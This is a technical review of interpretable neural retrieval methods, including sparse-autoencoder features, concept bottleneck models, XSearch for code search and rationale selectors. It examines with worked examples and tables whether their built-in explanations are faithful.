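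This evidence is weaker than it seems. Features that the query strongly activates tend to have directions that point towards the query's embedding, so removing the part of a document's embedding that lies along those directions will usually lower the similarity, whether or not the document activates the features. A stricter control would remove features that only the query activates, but Cai and colleagues used features that only the document activates. They also removed each set as a whole, so the result doesn't confirm the effect of any single feature in the list. An embedding in the study can have up to 256 active features, but the published examples show only three or four shared ones.

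Xetrieval's autoencoder had a lower reconstruction error than the ordinary one at every setting from 16 to 512 active features. Adding the similarities of the three predicted embeddings to the original score also improves retrieval. Average NDCG for the top ten results rose from 0.615 to 0.642 for the retriever e5-large, and from 0.632 to 0.634 for gte-large. The improved score doesn't use the autoencoder or its features.

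### Using the features as the index

Park and colleagues also ranked documents by the features themselves. Their retriever, CL-SR (Concept-Level Sparse Retrieval), treats each feature like a word in a variant of BM25:

$$s(q,d)=\sum_{i\in q\cap d}f_q(i)\,f_d(i)\,\text{IDF}(i)$$

The sum runs over the features that the query and the document share. $f_q$ and $f_d$ are a feature's activations in the query and the document, damped as BM25 damps word counts, and $f_d$ is also corrected for the document's total activation. Each row in the list of shared features is now a term in the sum, so the list produces the score. In the example with candidate A, "overwriting old values" and "keeping old values" would add nothing to the score because they are different features.

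The IDF weights also make the explanations more specific. Before weighting, the strongest feature in a passage about prices in the 1960s was "Definitions and concept distinctions in text". This feature is so common that weighting reduced its activation to zero, and "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" became the strongest.

The table shows how the number of active features affects CL-SR on MS MARCO. The reconstruction error is measured relative to always guessing the average embedding. In the intruder test, a language model was given nine passages that strongly activate a feature and one that doesn't, and had to find the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

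| Active features ($k$) | Reconstruction error | MRR, reconstructed embeddings | MRR, CL-SR | Intruder found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19% | 0.328 | 0.343 | 86% |
| 48 | 16% | 0.338 | 0.353 | 83% |
| 64 | 15% | 0.347 | 0.359 | 81% |
| 128 | 11% | 0.371 | 0.368 | 76% |

SimLM has an MRR of 0.411, so CL-SR's is 10% to 17% lower. That is still far above BM25's 0.183, and at least as good as the 0.340 of an early version of SPLADE, a retriever trained to give each text weights over a vocabulary, including words the text doesn't contain. On two smaller test sets, CL-SR with 128 features had an NDCG of 0.686 and 0.634, compared with SimLM's 0.714 and 0.697.

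More features improve the ranking but make each feature less coherent. Park and colleagues generated feature descriptions for the version with 32, which did best on the intruder test but was not their most accurate retriever.

They also tried CL-SR with raw activations, without damping or IDF weights, which makes its score the first sum in the similarity formula above. With 32 features, it reached an MRR of only 0.274, while the full similarity of the same reconstructions reached 0.328. Some of the gap arises because this version of CL-SR stores at most 24 features per passage, but the rest suggests that pairs of different features carry useful information that a list of shared features omits.

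CL-SR's formula also behaves less like BM25 than it appears. The constant $b$, which normally lies between 0 and 1, is 1.75 in the version with 32 features and 3 in the version with 128. At 3, the length correction becomes negative for any passage whose total activation is less than two-thirds of the average, and a weak activation can then count for more than a strong one. Park and colleagues chose these constants using the same MS MARCO queries as for the results they report in the table, which slightly favours CL-SR.

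*Latent Terms* criticizes CL-SR for losing so much accuracy even though its autoencoder was trained on the collection used for testing. *Latent Terms* instead trains an autoencoder on general educational web text and applies it to the embedding of each token rather than the final embedding, keeping 16 of 32,768 features per token. The method sums each feature's activations over the text and uses the square root of the sum as the word count in BM25. For both single-vector retrievers in the study, this ranked documents better than the retriever's own similarity score. Ranking by features therefore doesn't have to cause the loss seen in CL-SR, although a token-level index contains more information than a single embedding.

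### Concepts with names chosen in advance

An autoencoder finds features first, and they are named afterwards. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead start with a fixed list of named concepts, which has 15,000 entries for image search. They add one layer for images and one for texts to CLIP, a model that embeds both in the same space. Each layer outputs a number for every concept on the list.

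The layers learn from automatic labels. An object detector marks which concepts appear in a training image, and a language model's embeddings measure how closely a text relates to each concept's name. Training combines a loss for matching these labels with a loss for pairing images with the right texts. Unlike an autoencoder, the layers don't have to reconstruct the original embedding, so there is no reconstruction error to report.

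The score of image $x$ for text $y$ is a sum of products, one for each concept:

$$s(x,y)=e^{\tau}\sum_c\frac{I_c\,T_c}{\|I\|\,\|T\|}$$

$I_c$ and $T_c$ are the image's and the text's activations for concept $c$, with negative values set to zero, and $\tau$ is a learned constant. For the query "Give me a crane", the concept "cranes" had a normalized activation of 0.138 in the text and 0.340 in the retrieved image. Their product, 0.047, was the largest contribution before the constant factor was applied. "Construction site" contributed 0.019.

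The model computes the score from the explanation, as in CL-SR. Accuracy falls slightly for finding images and more for finding captions. The table shows the percentage of queries with a correct first result on two collections of captioned photographs.

| Task | CLIP | Concept model |
|---|---|---|
| Find the image, Flickr30k | 64.9 | 61.8 |
| Find the image, COCO | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| Find the caption, Flickr30k | 85.3 | 71.7 |
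| Find the caption, COCO | 56.3 | 41.9 |

A fixed list can lack concepts that a task requires. Without special training, the model identified bird species with 36.3% accuracy, compared with CLIP's 62.3%. Shi and colleagues suggest that the list has too few attributes that distinguish species. The layers can also pass on information that the concept names don't cover, a known problem with models of this kind.

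### Keywords for an adjusted embedding

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2026), in *IMRNNs*, adjust the embeddings for each query instead of breaking them down into features. Their method first compresses a document's embedding $h_d$ from 1,024 numbers to 256 with a learned matrix $P$. A small network then reads the query and outputs a matrix $W_q$ and a vector $b_q$, which change the compressed embedding:

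$$d'=W_q P h_d+b_q$$

A second network adjusts the query's embedding using the average of signals from all the documents. The model then standardizes the scale of the two adjusted embeddings and uses their cosine similarity as the relevance score.

To explain the result, Saxena and colleagues compute the change $\Delta=d'-Ph_d$ and map it back to 1,024 numbers with the pseudo-inverse of $P$:

$$P^{+}\Delta=P^\top(PP^\top)^{-1}\Delta$$

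Many vectors of 1,024 numbers compress to the same 256 numbers, and the pseudo-inverse returns the shortest of these vectors. The method compares this vector with the embedding of every token in the encoder's vocabulary and shows the closest tokens as keywords.

These keywords are post-hoc, and not aligned in Lobet and Chiaromonte's sense, because the model never uses them. They translate the change $\Delta$, which is part of the calculation, but deleting the keyword step would leave every score and ranking the same. CL-SR, by contrast, could not compute a score without its features. Saxena and colleagues disagree, saying that the keywords "are not post-hoc explanations" because they correspond to the transformations that changed the ranking.

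The translation is also unreliable. The token embeddings are the encoder's input, while $P^+\Delta$ lies in the space of its final output. Both have 1,024 dimensions, but nothing in the training of these adjustments makes a direction mean the same thing in both spaces. The method ranks tokens by the absolute value of the cosine, so a keyword may name something the adjustment moved the document away from. A document can also move far without getting closer to the query, and the keywords then describe a change that hardly affects the score.

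For the query "What currency is used in Mexico?", the keywords for the correct passage were "Airport", "Peso" and "Mexico", and those for the query were "Mexican" and "Ridges". Saxena and colleagues mention only "peso" and "Mexico" when they discuss the passage, though they acknowledge elsewhere that the mapping is approximate and that users often have to filter the keywords. Their evidence for the keywords consists of examples. A direct test would be to remove the part of $\Delta$ that points towards "peso" and check whether the passage drops in the ranking.

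The adjustment improves retrieval. With e5-large-v2 as the base model, it raised NDCG on all seven main datasets, from 0.63 to 0.66 on average. These figures aren't comparable with CL-SR's. The unadjusted model already has an MRR of 0.81 on MS MARCO, about twice SimLM's, so the test was probably much easier.

### Detecting wrong names

Shuffling all of CL-SR's feature descriptions would not change its rankings, so a test that removes features and measures the change in score can't detect a wrong description. In one version of Shi and colleagues' model, removing the three concepts that contributed most cut image classification accuracy from 81.7% to 12.9%, and the drop would have been the same whatever the concepts were called.

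Lobet and Chiaromonte consider this a basic weakness of models that learn their own features, because people have to interpret those features subjectively. They prefer a network that learns only the weights and applies them to features that are readable from the start, such as pixels. This approach is harder in search because the readable features are words, and the right result may not contain the query's words.

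Feature descriptions based on the passages that activate a feature most may not fit passages that activate it less. One passage in Park and colleagues' study lists related questions, including how to cure sunburn on the forehead and how long it takes to "cure" Restylane, a cosmetic filler. Its active features include "Legal and financial process of property foreclosure" and "Geographic and demographic data about Reston", probably because "forehead" shares a word piece with "foreclosure", and "Restylane" with "Reston". The descriptions fit the passages that activate these features most, but they would mislead anyone reading an explanation of this one. Even so, people who saw a query and two passages with such feature lists could usually tell which passage SimLM had ranked higher.

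Different features can also have the same name. In the pathogen example, the query activated feature 4166 and the wrong passage activated feature 8306, both listed as "Definitions of concepts involving multiple components or functions". Unless one number is a misprint, a reader would see a match that CL-SR does not count.

The intruder test measures whether a feature's strongest passages have something in common. It doesn't check the features' names, which the language model never sees. The features do much better on this test than SimLM's original coordinates, for which the model found the intruder only 46% of the time. But a random intruder is usually about a completely different subject, so a feature that is active for both overwriting and keeping old values could easily pass.

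Cai and colleagues test the feature descriptions more directly. They give a language model a description and a set of texts, half of which activate the feature, and ask which texts fit the description. Xetrieval's descriptions did better than those of the ordinary autoencoder and of an untrained one. The same language model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the descriptions and took the test, so it may have matched texts to its own vague descriptions more accurately than a person would.

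Choosing concept names first doesn't ensure that the model learns the concepts correctly. For the query "crane, the animal", Shi and colleagues' model retrieved a picture of the bird, but the concept "lobster" made the third-largest contribution. They also audited 60 concepts in a model for bird species by showing GPT-4o the images that activated each concept most, along with random ones. It judged 67% of the top images to match the concept's name, compared with 31% of the random images.

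They also tried correcting the model by raising the activations of concepts that the object detector had found in each image. This raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 81.7% to 87.1%. When they shuffled the concepts first, accuracy fell to 81.1%, so it matters which concepts are raised. However, the gain is not clear evidence that the concepts' names are right, because the detector had searched each image only for concepts associated with its correct class, and knowing those concepts reveals much about the class. In a separate test, removing all concepts not associated with the correct class raised accuracy to 86.5%.

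The detector's mistakes can also become part of the model. Shi and colleagues gave it 236 pairs of phrases that mention the same things but differ in what is happening, such as "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" and "dog resting beside a frisbee". It scored the correct phrase higher only 54% of the time and accepted 97% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o chose correctly in 83% of the pairs. A concept layer can't learn the difference between catching and resting from a detector that misses it, and code search requires equally fine distinctions, such as the one between overwriting a key and skipping it.

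## Whether a built-in explanation is faithful

XSearch and the transport models for ranking compute their scores from the matches they display. Anyone can redo the sum and get the same score, but that doesn't establish which text produced each match or what the match measures. Suppose XSearch displays a cosine of 0.85 for "overwrite existing keys" and highlights a line of code. The 0.85 went into the score, but it may have come largely from text outside that line, or it may measure something other than overwriting.

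### Information from the rest of the snippet

XSearch encodes a whole snippet before averaging the token embeddings within each line. Encoding mixes information across tokens, so a line's embedding can depend on text anywhere in the snippet. Suppose a function is named merge_and_overwrite, but its code skips existing keys. The name could move the embedding of the line that skips them closer to "overwrite existing keys", and the tool would then highlight that line with a high cosine similarity. XSearch drops lines without highlighted tokens from the matching, but only after encoding, so those lines can still influence the explanation even though they can't appear in it.

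This is an inference from the design, since Liu and colleagues don't measure how much of a line's cosine comes from other lines. But *Late Chunking* (Günther, Mohr and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two steps on ordinary text, encoding a whole document and then averaging the token embeddings within each passage, specifically to get context into each passage's embedding. Its example compares the word "Berlin" with three sentences from an encyclopedia article, encoded separately and then together.

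| Sentence | Cosine, encoded separately | Cosine, encoded together |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital and largest city of Germany... | 0.8486 | 0.8495 |
| Its more than 3.85 million inhabitants make it... | 0.7084 | 0.8249 |
| The city is also one of the states of Germany... | 0.7535 | 0.8498 |

When the three sentences are encoded together, the two that don't contain the word "Berlin" match it about as well as the one that does. The third sentence matches slightly better, so a tool that highlighted the best match would pick a sentence without the word. That wouldn't be exactly wrong, since "the city" is Berlin, but the highlight wouldn't show that the match depended on another sentence. This is one example from a small model, and without an unrelated word for comparison, it's unclear how much of the rise in match scores is specific to Berlin.

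Context usually helps retrieval. Günther and colleagues report that encoding the whole text first raised average NDCG from 0.524 to 0.543 for five-sentence passages, across three models and four datasets. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) also found that adding context to passage embeddings generally improves search across a collection. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) applies this approach to late-interaction models. A designer who removes context to get a cleaner explanation may therefore lose accuracy.

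What a line of code does also depends on its context. A line such as `a[k] = v` overwrites existing keys only if `a` is the first dictionary and the loop takes `k` and `v` from the second. An embedding of that line alone could hardly represent this requirement. The loop can legitimately affect the line's embedding because it determines what the line does, but the influence of the function's name is a shortcut because the name doesn't change what the line does.

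XSearch's training encourages each line's embedding to contain both information about the whole function and information specific to that line. Information about the whole function helps distinguish a concept's own code from code in other functions, which supply 62 of the 63 possible negatives when every query in the batch has two concepts. The remaining negative comes from the same function, so information that all the function's lines share can't separate it from the right line. That negative may have more influence than its share suggests, because the training favours negatives that the model scores as similar to the concept.

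The same problem can occur in the query. XSearch encodes the full query before averaging the embeddings of the words in "overwrite existing keys", so those embeddings may also contain information about merging dictionaries. The row for overwriting could then show a match that comes from merging.

XSearch's structure doesn't prevent it from relying on function names, although Liu and colleagues write that the model "structurally prevents reliance on partial token overlaps and superficial shortcuts" and use the function name as their main example of a shortcut. XSearch's better results on unfamiliar data suggest that it relies less on such cues than its base model does, but they don't show what produced any particular cosine.

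Swanson and colleagues avoid the problem in their models for forum posts and news articles by encoding each sentence separately, so deleting an unmatched sentence doesn't change the embeddings of the others. In the exact-$k$ version, the same $k$ pairs also remain optimal, because removing an unused option can't improve any other set of pairs. The explanation therefore omits no influence between sentences, though the encoder is still opaque within each sentence.

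### Selectors that pass on the answer

Select-and-Rank and similar models show the user the text that the final network received, but the prediction may not rest on the content of that text. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this problem with L2X, an existing method, trained to recognize handwritten digits. L2X's selector sees the whole image and picks some pixels, and its predictor names the digit from those pixels alone. With a single pixel, L2X was right 96.0% of the time.

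The position of a single pixel can serve as a code for a handwritten digit, even though the pixel itself can't show which digit it is. The selector recognizes the digit and then picks, say, one position for every image of a 3 and another for every image of a 7, so the predictor only has to learn the code. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 positions, enough for 9.6 bits, and naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the answer and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution to this kind of training problem selects at most one feature. A penalty on long rationales, meant to make explanations readable, therefore encourages the code.

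This can be detected with a separate evaluator trained on random selections in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being kept. Because the evaluator never learns from the selector's choices, it can't learn a code hidden in them. The table compares each method's own accuracy with the evaluator's accuracy on the same selected pixels.

| Method | Own predictor | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|
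| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The pixel L2X selects identifies the digit only slightly better than a random guess among ten. To fix this, Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X, which trains the predictor on random selections too, so the selector has to find pixels that are informative in themselves. Two radiologists ranked four methods on chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08.

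The evaluator's training does not prepare it for a single pixel, because the random selections it trains on contain about 392 of the 784 pixels. This hardly matters for L2X, since no evaluator could identify a digit from one pixel. It would matter more for a ranker that selects two sentences from a long document, so its evaluator should train on random selections of about that length.

Select-and-Rank can fail this way because its selector reads both the query and the document and is trained only on the quality of the final ranking. The selector could classify candidate B as relevant and pass the ranker the line that returns the result, but pass a comment from each candidate it classifies as irrelevant. If the ranker learned to score return lines highly, the ranking would be good but the explanation would be worthless. Such signalling is less necessary when the selector passes on 20 sentences,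 as Select-and-Rank's usually does, than when it passes on a single pixel, but it is still possible.

A selector can also use a feature to decide which evidence matters, then leave that feature out of the explanation. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain, where a blood test for heart injury determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to the risk of death. A selector can use the blood test to choose the right image without passing the test result to the predictor. In three artificial datasets with such a deciding feature, the jointly trained methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X always did. In legal search, the country named in a document's heading might determine which paragraphs matter without appearing in the rationale.

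According to *Invariant Rationalization* (2020), Mo Yu and colleagues had already pointed out this problem in 2019. Their remedy adds a third network to control the text the selector leaves out. If that text still reveals the answer, the rationale is incomplete. This would catch the one-pixel code, because nearly the whole digit remains outside the selection.

*This Reads Like That* (2023) describes another remedy, by Jacovi and Goldberg, who call such misleading rationales "Trojan explanations". Their model first predicts from the full text, then adds to the rationale until the rationale alone leads to the same prediction. The method in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) also looks for the rationale after the prediction. Both methods prevent the selector from passing a code to the predictor, but the explanation is no longer built in, because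 the prediction doesn't depend on the rationale.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) objects more generally that if nobody understands why the selector chose a passage, accepting the passage as an explanation is little better than accepting an opaque prediction. This objection seems too strong for a selector that passes an independent evaluation. Users would still not know why it chose the passage, but they would know that the passage supports the answer.

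XSearch's highlight heads cannot encode whether a query and a piece of code match, because the model encodes the two separately and each head receives only one of them. The heads are also trained on labels rather than on the ranking.

### Concept scores that contain something else

A score for a named concept can also carry extra information, a problem called concept leakage. Suppose a code search tool has a criterion called "works in place" but none for overwriting, and produces these invented scores:

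| Candidate | Works in place | Overwrites existing keys | Score for "works in place" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | 0.6 |
| B | yes | yes | 0.9 |
| C | no | yes | 0.2 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the criterion classifies all three candidates correctly, so an accuracy test would find no errors. But B scores 0.3 higher than A on a property they share. The extra 0.3 reflects overwriting, which the tool must account for to rank the candidates correctly but can record only in this criterion. The explanation that B wins because it works in place more fully is therefore false, even though the score does depend on this number.

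The risk arises when the list of concepts is incomplete and the training rewards good rankings. Both conditions hold to some extent for CREST's four models for trouble reports and for the concept layers that Shi and colleagues added to CLIP. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would remove the leak in the example, because A and B would then tie on working in place. The tool could no longer rank B above A, which would at least reveal that it lacks a criterion. Rounding doesn't always prevent leaks, since a model with many concepts can still encode information in a pattern of wrong yes-or-no scores, much as L2X does with the position of a pixel.

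Lobet and Chiaromonte raise a related objection to self-explaining neural networks, which multiply learned concepts by learned weights. They object that such a network combines the outputs of two black boxes, while an ordinary network has only one. Their own models, PiNets, learn only the weights, so the features can't carry hidden information, though the weights still can.

### Weights that add up but mean nothing

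In the PiNet experiment with triangles, each image has four quadrants, which may contain triangles, squares or circles, and the model has to detect whether there is a triangle. An encoder analyses the image, and a decoder turns the result into a weight between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The model multiplies each pixel's value by its weight and adds up the products to get its answer.

Lobet and Chiaromonte measure whether the weights find the triangles with a detection score:

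$$\text{detection}=\text{TDR}\times\text{TAR}$$

TDR is the average weight on triangle pixels, and TAR is 1 minus the average weight on all other pixels. A perfect map scores 1, while a map with the same weight $c$ everywhere scores $c(1-c)$, which is at most 0.25.

The naive version, whose decoder was too simple to represent where things are, classified accurately, but its detection score was close to chance. Lobet and Chiaromonte explain that the encoder had already computed the answer, and the decoder only passed it to the weights. If the encoder detects a triangle in the top left, the decoder can raise the weights in all four quadrants and still get the right total, so every weight contributes to the answer without showing where the triangle is.

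A matching model could fail in the same way. Its encoder could detect from the whole snippet that B merges dictionaries and overwrites keys, and put this information into every line's embedding. Both concepts would then match every line well, and small accidental differences would determine which line the tool highlights.

Decoders that preserve the layout of the image largely solved the problem for the triangles. Labels helped even more, and correct maps for only 25 images, about 3% of the training examples, made the detection score nearly perfect. XSearch's labels play a similar role by indicating which lines belong to each concept. They make a completely meaningless alignment unlikely, but they don't prevent a function name from raising the cosine of a correctly labelled line.

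Lobet and Chiaromonte also check whether an explanation depends on context. For example, in an image of a cat next to a litter box, a map can highlight only the cat even though the network needed the litter box to find the cat. To test for this, they multiply the image by its map, which removes most of what the map leaves out, and run the model again. If the answer changes, the explanation was either insufficient or dependent on the context. Training the model to produce similar maps both times made its answers more stable.

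### What XSearch's accuracy figures measure

One of Liu and colleagues' four research questions is whether XSearch's explanations are faithful. They compare the highlighted tokens and the matched lines with the labels on the CodeSearchNet test data. Precision and recall for highlighted tokens were high in all six languages. For matched lines, recall was above 80%, and in more than 88% of cases, at least one labelled line was among the three closest to the concept. They conclude that the explanations are "faithful to the ground truth".

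The ground truth here is GPT-4o's labels of what a reader would consider the right match. Anand and colleagues call this kind of evaluation reference-based, whereas a fidelity-based one checks how well an explanation reproduces the model's decisions. The figures therefore measure plausibility. If someone ranked code with an ordinary single-vector retriever and displayed XSearch's alignments next to the results, the alignments would agree with the labels just as often, even though they had no effect on the ranking.

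Even as a measure of plausibility, the top-three figure is lenient. If a function has six lines and two of them carry the label, three lines picked at random include at least one of the two with a probability of

$$1-\frac{\binom{4}{3}}{\binom{6}{3}}=1-\frac{4}{20}=80\%$$

With twelve lines, the figure is 45%. The right comparison depends on how long the functions are, and Liu and colleagues don't report a score for random choice. The score also uses only the closest line, so a labelled line ranked third doesn't count.

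The labels are imperfect. Developers who reviewed a sample agreed with GPT-4o's concepts and links in 88.3% of cases.

The test also covers only code that matches its query. Candidate A has no correct line for "overwrite existing keys", so a comparison with labelled lines can't assess what XSearch displays for that phrase. Most candidates in a real ranking are wrong in some way, and programmers need help rejecting them.

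Liu and colleagues report one test that alters the input, but they ran it on a competing retriever and report none for XSearch. The competitor, which has 7 billion parameters, had returned code that splits a string without building the dictionary the query asked for. When they masked the word "dictionaries" in the query, the query's embedding hardly changed, which is direct evidence that the word had little influence.

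### Keeping only the alignment

Swanson and colleagues come closer to testing faithfulness. They used e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They masked everything except each model's active alignments, meaning the word pairs with a weight above a threshold.

| Model | Share of words used | Accuracy, all weights | Accuracy, active alignments only |
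|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 37.9% | 82.1% | 76.3% |
| Sparse attention | 12.5% | 75.0% | 63.5% |
| Transport, exactly 2 pairs | 21.6% | not given | 81.3% |
| Transport, exactly 3 pairs | 29.6% | not given | 81.3% |
| Transport, optional matches | 69.1% | not given | 82.4% |

The attention models relied on many small weights that a short explanation would leave out. The transport models lost little, because all the pairs discarded at the default threshold of $0.01/(nm)$ together hold less than 1% of the plan's mass. Their accuracy holds up because of how they work, which is a real advantage over attention but not independent evidence about which words matter.

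The result also doesn't rule out that the model used information about the masked words. For this dataset, the model encodes each sentence as a whole before it matches the words, and the description of the test suggests that the masking came after the encoding. If so, the embedding of "sleeping" in "the man is not sleeping" could still contain information about the masked "not".

The chosen words' embeddings may contain information about the whole sentence, in which case it matters less which words the model picks. The human rationales give some reason to suspect this. With two pairs, the model's chosen words had an F1 score of 27.8 out of 100 for overlap with the words people had marked. With three pairs the score was 39.8, and accuracy stayed at 81.3%. But people may also have marked more words than the task requires, so the comparison proves nothing by itself. Masking the words before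 encoding would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Is XSearch's explanation aligned?

XSearch clearly meets two of Lobet and Chiaromonte's conditions for an aligned explanation, because the model itself produces the cosines and averages the highest ones to get its score.

Whether the cosines also apply to features that people can interpret depends on what one counts as the features. If they are the query's concepts, each with a fixed value of 1, the score is

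$$\text{sim}(q,c)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\pi_k}{K}\cdot 1$$

where $\pi_k$ is the best cosine for concept $k$. "Overwrite existing keys" is a phrase that anyone can read, so the list of contributions by concept is aligned, apart from clusters that make no sense. But XSearch also displays a line of code for each concept. The model doesn't apply its calculation to the text of that line. It uses the line's embedding, a learned feature that may contain information from the whole snippet. Under a strict reading, this part of the explanation isn't aligned.

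The naive PiNet shows that even full alignment wouldn't establish whether an explanation is true. Lobet and Chiaromonte therefore treat meaning, independence from context and sufficiency as separate requirements. For XSearch, it is still unknown how much the highlighted line contributed to the number next to it, and finding out would require an experiment.

### Deleting the matched line

The experiment would change the code, encode it again from scratch and rank the candidates again. XSearch's table of cosines makes a precise prediction for each change. Let $c_{kl}$ be the cosine between concept $k$ and line $l$. If someone deletes line $l^*$ and the other lines' embeddings don't depend on it, the score must fall by

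$$\Delta=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\max_l c_{kl}-\max_{l\ne l^*}c_{kl}\right)$$

The formula accounts for redundancy, which confounds ordinary deletion tests. If another line matches the concept almost as well as the deleted one, the predicted fall is small. The predicted fall is exactly zero if the deleted line is not the best match for any concept.

Suppose candidate B has these invented cosines:

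| Concept | Function header | Loop | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| merge two dictionaries | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| overwrite existing keys | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The score is (0.80 + 0.85) / 2, or 0.825, and the tool highlights the assignment for both concepts. The tester could then do the following:

1. Delete the assignment. The table predicts a score of (0.78 + 0.60) / 2, or 0.69.
2. Restore it and give the function a neutral name, such as "f". The header isn't the best match for either concept, and a less informative name shouldn't make it one, so the table predicts no change.
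3. Restore the name and remove "merge two dictionaries" from the query. The cosine between "overwrite existing keys" and the assignment should stay at 0.85.

If the actual score is 0.69 after the first change, to the highlighted line, and 0.825 after the second, to the function's name, the explanation is accurate for this snippet. If the scores are 0.66 and 0.70, changing the line lowered the score by 0.165 and changing the name lowered it by 0.125. In that case, the explanation omitted the name even though its effect was not far below that of the line.

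Renaming the function is the cleanest of these changes because the code still does the same thing, provided that the tester also renames any calls to it. Deleting a line can legitimately affect the other lines, because the loop and the assignment depend on each other. It also leaves broken code that the model never saw in training. Replacing the assignment with one that skips existing keys is more natural. The cosine for overwriting should then fall sharply. If it doesn't, the problem may lie in the line's own embedding rather than in the context.

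To test the ranking as well as the scores, the tester would apply each change to one of the top ten candidates at a time and record that candidate's new position. Kendall's tau between the predicted and actual orders would then measure the explanation's fidelity. The test should include wrong candidates such as A, which the comparison with labels leaves out.

If XSearch failed, research on image classifiers that compare parts of an image with stored examples suggests two ways to repair it. In these classifiers, the similarity for one part can depend on the rest of the image. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) builds a similar test into training. The network processes each image twice, the second time with everything outside the matched region masked, and learns to give that region the same similarity both times. *Pixel-Grounded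 Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) instead limits how much of the image can affect each part's embedding, and looks for a range narrow enough for a clear explanation but wide enough for accurate classification.

For code, the masked version would have to keep the lines that the matched line depends on, such as the loop around an assignment. It would be simpler to give functions random names during training so that the model can't rely on them. That would probably lower XSearch's accuracy on CodeSearchNet, where a function's name often describes what it does.

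## What built-in alignment costs and gains in retrieval

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that a model people can understand need not be less accurate than one they can't, contrary to what researchers often assume. She argues that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and that the larger this set is, the more likely it is to include a readable one. In her best-known example, which used data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use. She adds that a readable model helps its developers notice mistakes in the data, which can make the next version more accurate.

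Rudin makes this claim most firmly for data whose features already mean something, such as a person's age, and she concedes that readable models can be harder to build. A search engine for text or code has few such features. Two results from earlier sections also count against her claim. ILMART didn't quite match the opaque LambdaMART, even with named features, and CL-SR's ranking was 10% to 17% worse than that of the embedding model behind it. Designs that match parts of the query to parts of the document have come closer to their opaque counterparts.

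### XSearch on familiar and unfamiliar code

Liu and colleagues trained XSearch and eight other retrievers on CodeSearchNet, then tested them on CodeSearchNet and on CoSQA+, whose queries come from web searches rather than from code comments. The table shows the MRR for five of the models, averaged over six languages for CodeSearchNet. GraphCodeBERT is the encoder that XSearch starts from.

| Model | CodeSearchNet | CoSQA+ | XSearch's CoSQA+ score as a multiple |
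|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.713 | 0.020 | 16.6 |
| CoCoSoDa | 0.775 | 0.028 | 11.9 |
| RAPID | 0.760 | 0.054 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 0.718 | 0.240 | 1.4 |
| XSearch | 0.714 | 0.332 | 1 |

XSearch and GraphCodeBERT perform almost equally on CodeSearchNet. XSearch scored 0.028 higher than GraphCodeBERT on Python, but Liu and colleagues chose its thresholds on the Python test set. It scored 0.045 lower on PHP, where it came last of nine models. When queries rather than languages are weighted equally, XSearch falls about 0.004 behind. It also had the benefit of GPT-4o's labels, which GraphCodeBERT did not, so the design itself may reduce accuracy somewhat on familiar data. CoCoSoDa, a single-vector retriever with a different training objective, scores about 0.06 higher than both.

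On CoSQA+, XSearch clearly did best. Liu and colleagues report a 15-fold improvement over "eight state-of-the-art retrievers", but that holds only against the weakest of them. The improvement is 6-fold over RAPID, the best of the other small encoders, and 1.4-fold over the Qwen model. The 1.4-fold improvement is still impressive because the Qwen model has 56 times as many parameters as XSearch.

The scores near zero are somewhat suspect. GraphCodeBERT scored 0.692 on CodeSearchNet's Python queries, with 43,827 functions to search, but only 0.020 on CoSQA+, which is also in Python and has 51,516. That difference in size can't explain the drop. Liu and colleagues blame shortcuts such as function names, which work on CodeSearchNet but fail elsewhere.

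Single-vector retrievers for ordinary text don't usually collapse like this on unfamiliar data. In *FLINT*, Handa, Arabzadeh and Zaharia (2026) tested one on 12 search tasks from different fields. Its average NDCG was 0.449, against 0.534 for a late-interaction model. It failed almost completely on BrowseComp+, a set of difficult research questions, scoring 0.022 against 0.135. Part of XSearch's lead may therefore reflect weak baselines. None of the eight baselines is a general-purpose embedding model such as Qwen3 Embedding, which would be a more demanding test.

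For CoSQA+, where a query can have several correct answers, Liu and colleagues report both the MRR and a "multi-choice" version of it. They define both by the rank of the highest-placed correct answer, so the two should be equal. But XSearch scores 0.332 on one and 0.242 on the other, so at least one of the definitions doesn't match the calculation. The top four models are in the same order on both measures.

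### Strictness and mistakes

Liu and colleagues attribute XSearch's lower scores on CodeSearchNet to its strictness, but the 93 failures they analysed only partly support this. Superfluous concepts in the query caused 32.3% of the failures, while merged, missed or badly aligned concepts caused 49.5%. Better clustering and alignment could therefore prevent more failures than a more lenient scoring rule.

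Whether strictness is a fault in the other 30 cases depends on where the query came from. A comment in CodeSearchNet may mention a purpose or background that the code doesn't implement. Whoever wrote the comment wasn't asking for anything, so it makes no sense to penalize the code for leaving that out. But a programmer who types "overwrite existing keys" into a search box probably means it as a requirement. A benchmark made from comments may therefore underrate strict matching.

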